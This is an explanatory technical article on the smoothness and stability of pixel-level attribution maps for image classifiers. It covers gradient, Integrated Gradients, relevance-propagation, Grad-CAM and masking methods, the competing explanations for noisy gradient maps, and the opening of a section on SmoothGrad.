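# Smoothness and stability of pixel-level attribution maps for image classifiers

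## What an attribution map shows, and what smooth and stable mean

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered when a classifier assigned the image to a class. Researchers use these maps, also called saliency maps, sensitivity maps or heatmaps, to find out what a trained network relies on. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) cites a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. A map with high scores on the snow and low scores on the animal would reveal that shortcut.

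Maps made from gradients take little computation, but they often look like scattered dots, and they can change a lot when the image changes too little for anyone to see. Several methods aim to make the maps look more like the whole, continuous objects people see. Researchers disagree about how far the smoother maps also describe the classifier better.

### The class score and the raw gradient map

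An image classifier takes an image's pixel values $x$ and outputs one number per class. Most work on attribution maps concerns convolutional neural networks, which compute these numbers in layers. Convolutional layers slide small learned filters over the image, rectifiers (ReLUs) replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score $S_c(x)$, or logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A softmax function usually then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

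Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a case where importance is easy to define. If the score is linear in the pixels, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, then the size of the weight $w_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any one image $x_0$, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

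$$M_i = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

This array is the raw gradient map. Computing it takes one backward pass, which uses the same backpropagation as training but continues to the input pixels. A large value means that a tiny change in that pixel would change the class score a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, so they used the map to build an object locator. It had 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge without any training on object positions, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on them. Because this early map might highlight only the most telling part of an object, they used colour segmentation to spread the high scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour and cover more of the object.

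Papers differ on whether they explain a class's score or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximised the score, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Several later methods nevertheless explain the probability. This choice alone can make two maps of the same image disagree.

### Other ways of scoring pixels

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself:

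$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear classifier, this is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. In a deep network it is only an approximation, and it can be zero for a pixel that affects the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-pixel example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the pixel gets zero attribution, although it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

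Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ (usually black) to the real image, and multiplies the average by the pixel difference:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is whichever output the map is meant to explain. In the one-pixel example, the derivative is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the pixel difference of 2 gives the pixel a score of 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference in output between image and baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line bring the sum to within 5% of that difference.

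Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a short list of axioms singles out this method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offer four repaired versions. None of the original axioms requires neighbouring pixels to get similar scores, or similar images to get similar maps.

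Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output value and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit fed forward. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule as

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R$ is the relevance. The total stays constant from layer to layer. A positive score on a pixel counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. The rule looks quite unlike a gradient, but the distance is sometimes nil: Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list a common variant that reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias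 terms. On such a network the relevance map has to contain whatever scatter the gradient contains.

Grad-CAM works further up in the network. A late convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which records where one learned feature occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add the grids up and drop the negative values:

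$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

with $Z$ the number of positions in the grid.

Occlusion scores a patch $p$ of the image without using gradients, by covering the patch and measuring the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In an image of a Pomeranian, the probability of that breed dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face.

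Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the single sliding square with $N$ random masks $M_n$, each of which dims many parts of the image at once:

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M] \, N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n) \, M_n(i)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel scores high if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel stays visible.

### Why some maps are fine and others coarse

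The raw gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all compute attributions at the input layer. They give each pixel its own score, and their formulas don't require neighbouring pixels to have similar scores.

Grad-CAM stops earlier, and for the widely used VGG network its map is a grid of 14 by 14 scores, which bilinear interpolation stretches to the size of the image. If the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each score covers an area of 16 by 16 pixels. The map cannot show a dot smaller than that, even if the classifier depends on it. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map finds the cat easily but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The stripes appeared only after they multiplied the map by one with pixel-level detail.

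Occlusion maps are smooth because the windows overlap. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-pixel square and a step of 8 pixels, so neighbouring squares share seven eighths of their area and will usually get similar scores. For their own method, RISE, they drew random grids of 7 by 7 cells and interpolated them up to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes each cell 32 pixels wide. They state that the interpolation results in a smooth map. They also chose coarse masks because switching single pixels on and off could cause large swings in the classifier's output from slight changes in the image. Coarse masks avoid these swings, so the map can't show them.

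A later review, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), credits the soft masks of RISE with "smooth, noise-free saliency maps" that agree better with human explanations. The maps are smooth because the masks are smooth, regardless of the classifier. "Noise-free" is a stronger claim than Petsiuk and colleagues make. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and they show failure cases in which background noise remains, partly because the masks are only a sample of those possible.

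### From scores to a picture

Each step in turning a list of scores into a picture changes how noisy the result looks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) go through several of these steps and judge them by eye in *SmoothGrad*, the paper that proposed averaging maps over noisy copies of an image.

A colour image has three values per pixel, so the gradient does too. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three in absolute value, but they can also be added. If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.9, −0.8 and 0, the largest absolute value is 0.9 and the sum is 0.1, so the pixel looks bright under the first rule and nearly black under the second.

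Taking absolute values can remove roughness altogether. A row of scores (1, −1, 1, −1) changes sign at every pixel, but its absolute values are (1, 1, 1, 1), a uniform bright patch. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They explain that the sign there depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background produce opposite signs. The sign carries information for handwritten digits, which are always white in the dataset they used. It can also carry information in medical images. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs in a map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and saw negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around the rim, which absolute values would have merged into one blob.

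Gradient maps also tend to have a few pixels with values far above the rest. If such a map is scaled so that the largest value is white, it may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224 by 224 image the same value. This makes the object visible, along with any weak scatter in the background.

Multiplying the scores by the image gives a sharper map, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even if the scores have none. Black pixels are stored as zero, so their product is zero whatever their score. If a classifier correctly found a black ball on a white background, the ball would be missing from the map. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input include a similar multiplication in their definitions,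 which makes it hard to separate the method from the way its results are displayed.

Finally, the software rescales the numbers to a range from 0 to 1 and assigns them colours, often on the "jet" scale, which runs from blue to red. This step can do harm, as a small example further down shows.

### Rough but stable, smooth but unstable

A map can be "smooth" or "stable" in several senses, and it can have one of these properties without the others. Spatial smoothness means that neighbouring pixels within a map have similar scores. It is commonly measured by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring scores, which is lower for smoother maps. Input stability means that a classifier's maps are similar for two nearly identical images with the same prediction. Retraining stability means that maps of the same image are similar across classifiers that have the same design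 but were trained with different data or a different random seed.

Two classifiers that look at just four pixels in a row are enough to pull these apart. Take

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_3$$

The raw gradient map of $f_1$ is (1, 0, 1, 0) for every image. Its total variation is 3, so it is as rough as a map of four scores between 0 and 1 can be. It is also perfectly stable, because it stays the same however the image changes. And it is correct, because $f_1$ depends only on pixels 1 and 3. Blurring the map to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would reduce the total variation to zero, but it would give half the credit to pixels that don't affect $f_1$. The blurred map would be smoother but less faithful, meaning that it would reflect less accurately what the classifier used.

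Now take

$$f_2 = \max\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \; \frac{x_3 + x_4}{2}\right)$$

for the image (0.50, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49). The left pair has the larger average, so the map is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0): two flat patches, with a total variation of only 0.5. Add 0.02 to the last two pixels, about five grey levels out of 255. The right pair now wins and the map becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The score has moved from 0.50 to 0.51, and if the rival class stands at 0.30 the prediction is the same. Yet the two maps have no important pixel in common.

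Real networks contain many instances of this mechanism. Simonyan and colleagues explain that a max-pooling layer passes the gradient back only to the largest input in each neighbourhood. When the two largest inputs are nearly equal, a small change can redirect the whole gradient from one to the other.

Other methods applied to $f_2$ give mixed results on whether the derivative causes the jump. The table shows these results, calculated by hand with black as both the baseline and the covering colour. Occlusion covers one pair at a time, and random masking keeps each pair visible half the time.

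| Method | Original image | After adding 0.02 to pixels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.255, 0.255) |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0.01, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.01, 0.01) |
| Random masking | (0.50, 0.50, 0.495, 0.495) | (0.505, 0.505, 0.51, 0.51) |

Integrated Gradients jumps like the raw gradient, because the same pair stays ahead along the whole line from black to the input. Occlusion also switches sides, but its scores are tiny because when either pair is covered, the other keeps the output almost unchanged. Random masking hardly changes, because it scores each pair partly by its effect when the other is hidden. All of these maps are accurate about $f_2$, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while the masking score measures how well the classifier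 works with large parts of the image missing.

The colour scale can make a small change in the masking scores look large. If each map is stretched so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, the first map, (0.50, 0.50, 0.495, 0.495), becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), and the second becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). The highlighted area moves from one side of the picture to the other, although no score changed by more than 0.015.

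Retraining stability does not follow from either of the other properties. Suppose that pixels 1 and 2 were always equal in the training images. Training could then produce $x_1 + x_3$ in one run and $x_2 + x_3$ in the next, with the same output for every training image. Each classifier has a perfectly input-stable map, but one map is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 1, 1, 0). The raw gradients should differ here, because the classifiers are different functions that agree on the training data. If the two runs had produced the same function with different internal weights, the gradients would have been identical. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it of any attribution method.

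### Whose noise it is

Scattered dots in a map may come from the classifier, the attribution method or the display, and how smoothing affects the map's faithfulness depends on their source. The dots in the map of $f_1$ come from the classifier, so smoothing them away hides something true about the classifier. The speckle that a limited number of masks leaves in a RISE map comes from the method, and more masks would reduce it. Background scatter that appears only after capping comes partly from the display, and a different colour scale would make it fade without changing any scores.

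For a four-pixel classifier, the formula shows whether the dots in an attribution map reflect how the classifier works. A trained network has far too many weights for anyone to work this out by reading them. Smilkov and colleagues concede that nobody can tell in advance whether this noise reflects how networks classify or something more superficial. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty finding an empirical test of attribution methods, because a bad result on any test they could think of might have come from the altered images, a fault in the network or a fault in the method. They therefore turned to axioms, but their axioms don't address the dots.

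## Why raw gradient maps are noisy: the competing explanations

Researchers have offered six main explanations for the scattered dots in raw gradient maps. In five of these, the dots are a side effect of kinks in the class score, the depth of the network, saturation, irrelevant features that pass through unfiltered, or the layers that shrink the image. According to the sixth, the dots are accurate because the classifier does use scattered pixels. Several explanations can be true of the same map.

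### Derivatives that jump

A network built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible images into a huge number of regions. Within each region the class score is linear in the pixels, so the raw gradient map is constant. At the border between regions, a ReLU switches on or off or a max-pooling unit selects a different input, and the map jumps. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the maps on the two sides similar.

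Smilkov and colleagues suggested that much of the visible noise consists of such jumps, which they regard as essentially meaningless. They took one image and moved it in small steps towards a copy with faint random noise. The first and last images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed a great deal, even when measured as fractions of the largest derivative in the whole map.

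The plot covers one pixel of one image along one line, and Smilkov and colleagues call their case a plausibility argument that needs more evidence. The plot is also more direct evidence about input stability than about spatial smoothness. A map looks scattered only if the derivatives of neighbouring pixels vary independently. If they varied together, each map would be smooth but would differ from the maps of nearby images, and a plot of a single pixel doesn't show which is the case. If the explanation is right, though, the derivative averaged over nearby images should be more informative than the derivative at one point, which is the reasoning behind SmoothGrad.

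### How far a map can move

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out a limit on the movement of a map for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. Here $w$ holds one weight per pixel and $H$ is a smooth activation function. The raw gradient map is $H'(w \cdot x)\, w$. If the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, and $s$ and $s'$ stand for $w \cdot x$ and $w \cdot x'$, the map moves by

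$$|H'(s') - H'(s)| \, \|w\|$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two slopes equals $H''(\xi)(s' - s)$ for some $\xi$ between $s$ and $s'$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|s' - s|$ is at most $\|w\| \, \|x' - x\|$. Together these give

$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

The map therefore moves little if the activation function has low curvature and the weights are small.

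The proof doesn't work for ReLU. A ReLU's slope is 0 on one side of the kink and 1 on the other, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. Putting zero into the bound would wrongly imply that the map never changes. Take $w = (3, -4)$, which has length 5, and an image very close to $(0.4, 0.3)$, where $w \cdot x$ is nearly zero. Changing the image by 0.0004 can move $w \cdot x$ from 0.001 to −0.001. The map then jumps from $(3, -4)$ to $(0, 0)$, a distance of 5, and any smaller change that crosses the kink causes the same jump. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline jumps at the same place, from about $(1.2, -1.2)$ to $(0, 0)$.

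Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU whose sharpness depends on a number $\beta$:

$$H(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta s}\right)$$

Softplus has slope $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta s})$ and curvature $\beta \, p (1 - p)$. Since $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of $1/4$ at $p = 1/2$, the curvature is at most $\beta/4$. With $\beta = 10$, the change of 0.0004 moves the map by at most $2.5 \times 25 \times 0.0004 = 0.025$, compared with 5 for ReLU. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit.

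Even for a smooth activation, the bound only concerns how stable the map is when the input changes. The map of a single-layer model is always a multiple of $w$, so if $w$ looks like scattered dots, every map does too, however little the map changes with the input.

A deep network has no single $w$. A change in the image affects different units in different layers, so the map's pattern can change as well as its strength. If all the activations are smooth, a similar bound holds with the largest curvature of the entire class score in place of $\sup|H''| \, \|w\|^2$. That curvature is rarely available. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that the constants describing how fast a deep network and its gradient can change are generally intractable. Bhusal and colleagues use their bound to motivate changes in how networks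 are trained, and it has little use beyond that.

### Depth and shattered gradients

The number of kinks in a network grows with its depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that in plain deep networks, the gradients at two different inputs have almost no similarity. They first plotted the gradient of a toy network, with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs per layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the plot looks like a random walk, in which nearby inputs have similar gradients, but with 24 layers it looks like white noise, where even nearby inputs have unrelated gradients.

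The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths through it. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is active, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on how many active paths they share. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both inputs. The two inputs then share half of their active units in each layer, which gives a correlation of $(1/2)^L$ after $L$ layers.

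Skip connections copy a layer's input to its output, adding a route that no ReLU can block. In each layer, this route adds 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradients, while the route through the ReLUs adds 1 to the variance and only 1/2 to the covariance. The ratio of covariance to variance per layer therefore rises from 1/2 to $1.5/2 = 3/4$, which still gives exponential decay. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, makes the decay much slower, especially if a small factor $\beta$ (unrelated to the softplus sharpness) also scales down what each layer adds to the copy.

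| Network | Correlation after $L$ layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | $(1/2)^L$ | about $10^{-30}$ |
| Skip connections only | $(3/4)^L$ | about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation, $\beta = 1$ | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.1 |
| The same with $\beta = 0.1$ | about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ for very large $L$ | 0.7 |

The proofs cover fully connected networks, but Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At 50 layers, the gradients still had visible structure in networks with skip connections but not in those without.

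This result has large gaps as an explanation of noisy attribution maps. The correlations are between gradients at different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map. The analysis also applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Myana and colleagues nevertheless cite it as one reason trained networks have irregular gradients. Two nearly identical images also share far more than half of their active units. If they shared 99% in each layer, the same counting of paths would give a correlation of $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, after 50 layers. That is low enough to change a map noticeably, but much higher than the correlation for white noise.

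Shattering also can't explain the noise in networks that largely avoid it. ResNet50 has skip connections and batch normalisation, which reduce shattering, yet *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) reports much more fine detail in the network's gradient-based maps than in maps from occlusion or random masking.

### Saturation

Saturation darkens pixels that should be bright. A class score can flatten out once enough evidence for the class is present, as the one-pixel function in the previous section does beyond $x = 1$. A small change to a dog's ear then hardly affects the score, so the ear is dark in the map even though it helped produce the high score.

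Saturation explains missing pixels more easily than extra dots, but it can also make extra dots appear when the display scales the map so that its largest value is white. Suppose the derivatives are 0.50 on the dog and 0.05 in the background. The background then appears at 10% brightness. If saturation reduces the derivatives on the dog to 0.06, the same background appears at 83%.

Myana and colleagues tracked a network's output along the straight line from a black image to the real one and averaged it over 100 ImageNet photographs. The output was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. They describe the gradients on the two flat stretches as noisier. The raw gradient map uses the gradient at the real image, which is at the end of the second flat stretch.

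Saturation is unlikely to be the main cause, because Integrated Gradients also includes the stretch where the output changes rapidly, yet it doesn't remove most of the noise. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found that averaging raw gradients over noisy copies of an image gave consistently more coherent maps than Integrated Gradients, and that the same averaging improved Integrated Gradients too. These were judgments by eye, but Myana and colleagues also conclude that integration averages out only part of the fluctuation.

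### Irrelevant features and RectGrad

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that researchers were building new attribution methods on these explanations without testing them. They proposed that the maps are noisy because a ReLU passes every positive value, whether or not it matters for the class. Grass behind a dog, for example, activates filters for edges and textures. These activations pass forward through the network, and the gradient flows back to the grass through the same active ReLUs. Kim and colleagues also observed that small gradients in the background grew as the backward pass multiplied them layer after layer.

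Kim and colleagues first tested the claim that the noise is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network uses to classify the image. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels and trained a convolutional network on the altered images. The corner was useless for telling the classes apart, and accuracy hardly changed. The raw gradient maps still had nonzero scores there, so Kim and colleagues concluded that such maps can be unfaithful.

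That conclusion is too strong. The patch carries no information about the class, but a gradient measures whether changing the patch would change the score, and it may well. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment to compare methods, they put the same patch in a corner of every image. A network can't learn about the class from a patch that never varies, but training on it also doesn't teach the network to ignore changes there. To show that the map was wrong about the network, they would have had to alter the patch and find that the score stayed the same.

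Kim and colleagues' second experiment used 100 correctly classified images with the object outlined. They switched off activations inside the network in random order, either on the object or in the background, and recorded the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Switching off object activations reduced the lead more. But after inspecting the activations by eye, they judged that the network kept background and object features about equally often. Their explanation depends heavily on this observation, which they left for others to quantify. Neither experiment tests kinks or saturation as explanations.

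Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU if the unit's activation $a_i$ is positive. RectGrad lets it through only if the activation times the arriving gradient exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

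Kim and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ from the activations (3, 2, 1, 0). Ordinary backpropagation blocks the inactive fourth unit and passes on the gradients (1, 10, −100, 0). The products of activation and gradient are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so if only the highest product exceeds the threshold, RectGrad passes on (0, 10, 0, 0). It drops the third unit, which has the largest effect, because that unit lowers the class score. In most of their comparisons, they set the threshold at the 98th percentile of each layer, and they multiply the final result by the image and remove negative values.

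On CIFAR-10, RectGrad put a smaller share of its total score on the background than the other methods did and had the lowest total variation. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every image, retrained the network and measured the remaining accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the method had found more important pixels. RectGrad scored 0.5385, gradient times input 0.5408, a random order 0.5562 and the raw gradient 0.5568. When they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels and measured the loss of accuracy, RectGrad had a much clearer lead, with 0.3382 against 0.3928 for the next best method and 0.4455 for the raw gradient. The raw gradient did no better than a random order on either test.

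RectGrad thus seems good at finding pixels that a network doesn't need, but this doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated the method. Its threshold removes weak signals in every layer regardless of their origin, so it would also reduce noise from kinks or pooling.

### The grid left by downsampling

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, using max-pooling or strided convolutions, which move the filter more than one pixel at a time. During backpropagation, the gradient spreads unevenly from a small grid to a larger one.

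Suppose a classifier applies max-pooling to a row of eight pixels, (2, 5, 4, 1, 3, 6, 7, 2), keeping the larger value in each pair, and then adds the results to get $5 + 4 + 6 + 7 = 22$. Only the larger pixel in each pair receives a gradient, so the map is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). A second max-pooling layer would keep only 5 and 7, making the map (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). If the classifier instead used a single average-pooling layer, every pixel would get 0.5.

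A strided convolution produces a regular pattern even without a contest between pixels. Let a filter with weights (1, 1, 1) move along seven pixels in steps of two, and add up its outputs:

$$(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + (x_3 + x_4 + x_5) + (x_5 + x_6 + x_7)$$

Pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows and the others lie in one, so the map is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1) for every image. In two dimensions, the same overlap produces a checkerboard pattern.

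Muzellec and colleagues found such checkerboards in the gradients of ResNet50 and VGG16. To measure the checkerboards, they used a Fourier transform to split each gradient into coarse and fine patterns, then compared the strength of the two. Networks with average-pooling had much less fine detail in their gradients than the same designs with max-pooling. Untrained networks behaved much like trained ones, so this part of the noise can't come from what the network learned. In VGG16, max-pooling with a step of one pixel added less fine detail than with a step of two, while a step of four added about as much as a step of two. Some fine detail remained even with average-pooling.

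This explanation has the best support of those so far, because Muzellec and colleagues changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change with it. They also use the finding to justify FORGrad, a filter that removes fine detail from gradients.

### Noise that is faithful

Every raw gradient map is faithful in the narrow sense that it accurately shows how the classifier's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The checkerboard in the last example correctly shows that pixels 3 and 5 count double. The dispute is about whether this response is a good measure of what the classifier uses to recognise a dog.

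Adversarial examples are a reason to think that the scattered dots in a gradient map carry information about the classifier. These images contain changes that people can't see but that mislead the classifier, and Smilkov and colleagues note that researchers have made them by exploiting the few pixels with very high gradients. If changing those pixels changes the classifier's answer, the classifier depends on them in some way. Adversarial training also makes the maps from standard attribution methods cleaner, which suggests that part of the scatter comes from the classifier and not from the method.

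Muzellec and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the fine detail in a gradient is uninformative and can count as noise. They tested whether it is needed to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly. As they removed more of the fine detail, the gradient's predictions remained almost as good as before, while a gradient of zeros or one with shuffled values did much worse.

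How much this proves depends on which changes to the image one tests. The classifier $f_1 = x_1 + x_3$ from the previous section has the map (1, 0, 1, 0), which blurring turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If all four pixels become brighter by 0.01, both maps correctly predict that the output rises by 0.02. If the pixels instead change by (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01), the output again rises by 0.02, but the blurred map predicts no change. Fine detail in a gradient therefore matters when the changes to an image are also fine, as adversarial changes can be.

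Some of the dots may also be faithful under the feature experiment by Kim and colleagues. It showed that background activations matter less than object activations, but the classifier could still use some of both.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then mix the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. Standard vision transformers have no max-pooling and usually replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU. Kinks therefore can't explain the noise in their gradient maps, though their gradients can still change very quickly.

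In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation that depends on the input $X$, such as mixing tokens with the current attention weights. By the product rule, the layer's derivative is the sum of $L(X)$, the operation the layer applies, and a term for how $L$ changes with $X$. They call this second term operator variation and argue that it can amplify fine, unstable patterns.

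A function can stay close to a straight line while its derivative fluctuates widely. For example, let $f(x) = g(x)\,x$ with $g(x) = 1 + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$. The factor $g$ stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so $f(x)$ is always within 1% of $x$. The derivative is $g(x) + x\,g'(x)$. Near $x = 1$, the first term stays close to 1 while the second swings between −10 and 10, so the derivative looks like mostly noise.

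*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) identifies a different fault in the same components. In a ReLU network, gradient times input, plus similar terms for the biases, adds up to the output, but in a transformer it doesn't. If a layer multiplies two quantities whose scores each add up correctly, the sum is twice the output, as with $f(x) = x \cdot x$, where $x f'(x) = 2x^2$. Layer normalisation divides its input by the input's spread, so making the input 1% larger has almost no effect, and the scores add up to nearly zero. *LibraGrad* corrects this by treating attention weights, the gates in GELU and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass.

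They tested the repair by deleting the highest-scoring parts of images first and measuring how quickly a standard vision transformer's predictions broke down. Higher is better on this measure, and a random order gets 26.9 on average over four datasets. The repair raised a method that combines scores from all layers from 48.1 to 62.8, but it raised gradient times input only from 37.0 to 38.1. On X-ray images, gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6, contrary to the claim of "universally better" attributions in the paper's title. The gradients are imbalanced, but correcting this does little to improve scores computed at the pixels.

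The grid explanation also applies to vision transformers. Turning patches into tokens is equivalent to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, and the gradient returns to every patch through the same weights. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares two ResNets with a vision transformer, using gradient-based maps that link a test image to a training image. Only the transformer consistently showed a visible patch structure, even though each map was an average over 20 noisy copies. Wróbel and colleagues also found that grid patterns remained after they removed the operator variation and were similar from one image to the next. Such a pattern is rough but stable, so averaging over random noise removes little of it.

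Other architectures produce different patterns in their gradient maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that the maps of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, have a fine texture aligned with those windows, though this was observed by eye and not measured. Muzellec and colleagues found that their filter helped a vision transformer less than it helped convolutional networks. They attribute this to the transformer's smoother gradients and its lack of max-pooling and striding, but the step from patches to tokens is itself a form of striding.

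The evidence on the remaining explanations is thinner. The shattering theorems apply to ReLU networks, and transformers have skip connections, which should slow any such decay. Saturation doesn't require ReLUs and can occur in attention, where the weights hardly change with the input once one token has nearly all the weight. Irrelevant features should pass through a transformer at least as easily as through a convolutional network, since GELU rarely blocks a signal completely and attention mixes tokens from the entire image, but Kim and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

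For transformers, it is harder to tell whether the noise is faithful, because both repairs discard part of the true derivative. Wróbel and colleagues justify this by saying that they want to explain the operation the network applied to the image, not its response to an infinitely small change. But the attention weights help determine the network's answer. If some pixels matter mainly because they direct attention to a dog's ears, the cleaner map will understate their influence, because the repairs remove much of it. Myana and colleagues keep the exact gradients for their own method and warn that modified backward passes need careful interpretation.

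## Averaging over noisy copies: what the mathematics shows

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad to address derivatives that change sharply between nearly identical images. Later work has explained exactly what its average over noisy copies computes and how stable that average is. Whether the average also describes the classifier better depends on what the map is used for.

### The algorithm and its first tests

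SmoothGrad works on any trained classifier without changing it. The user chooses a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$, and the program then takes four steps:

1. Add a random number to every pixel value of the image, using a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the raw gradient map of this noisy copy for the class in question.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh noise until there are $n$ maps.
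4. Average the maps pixel by pixel.

In symbols, with $M$ for the raw gradient map and $z_k$ for the noise in copy $k$:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + z_k)$$

This costs $n$ backward passes instead of one. The second step can also use another attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients.

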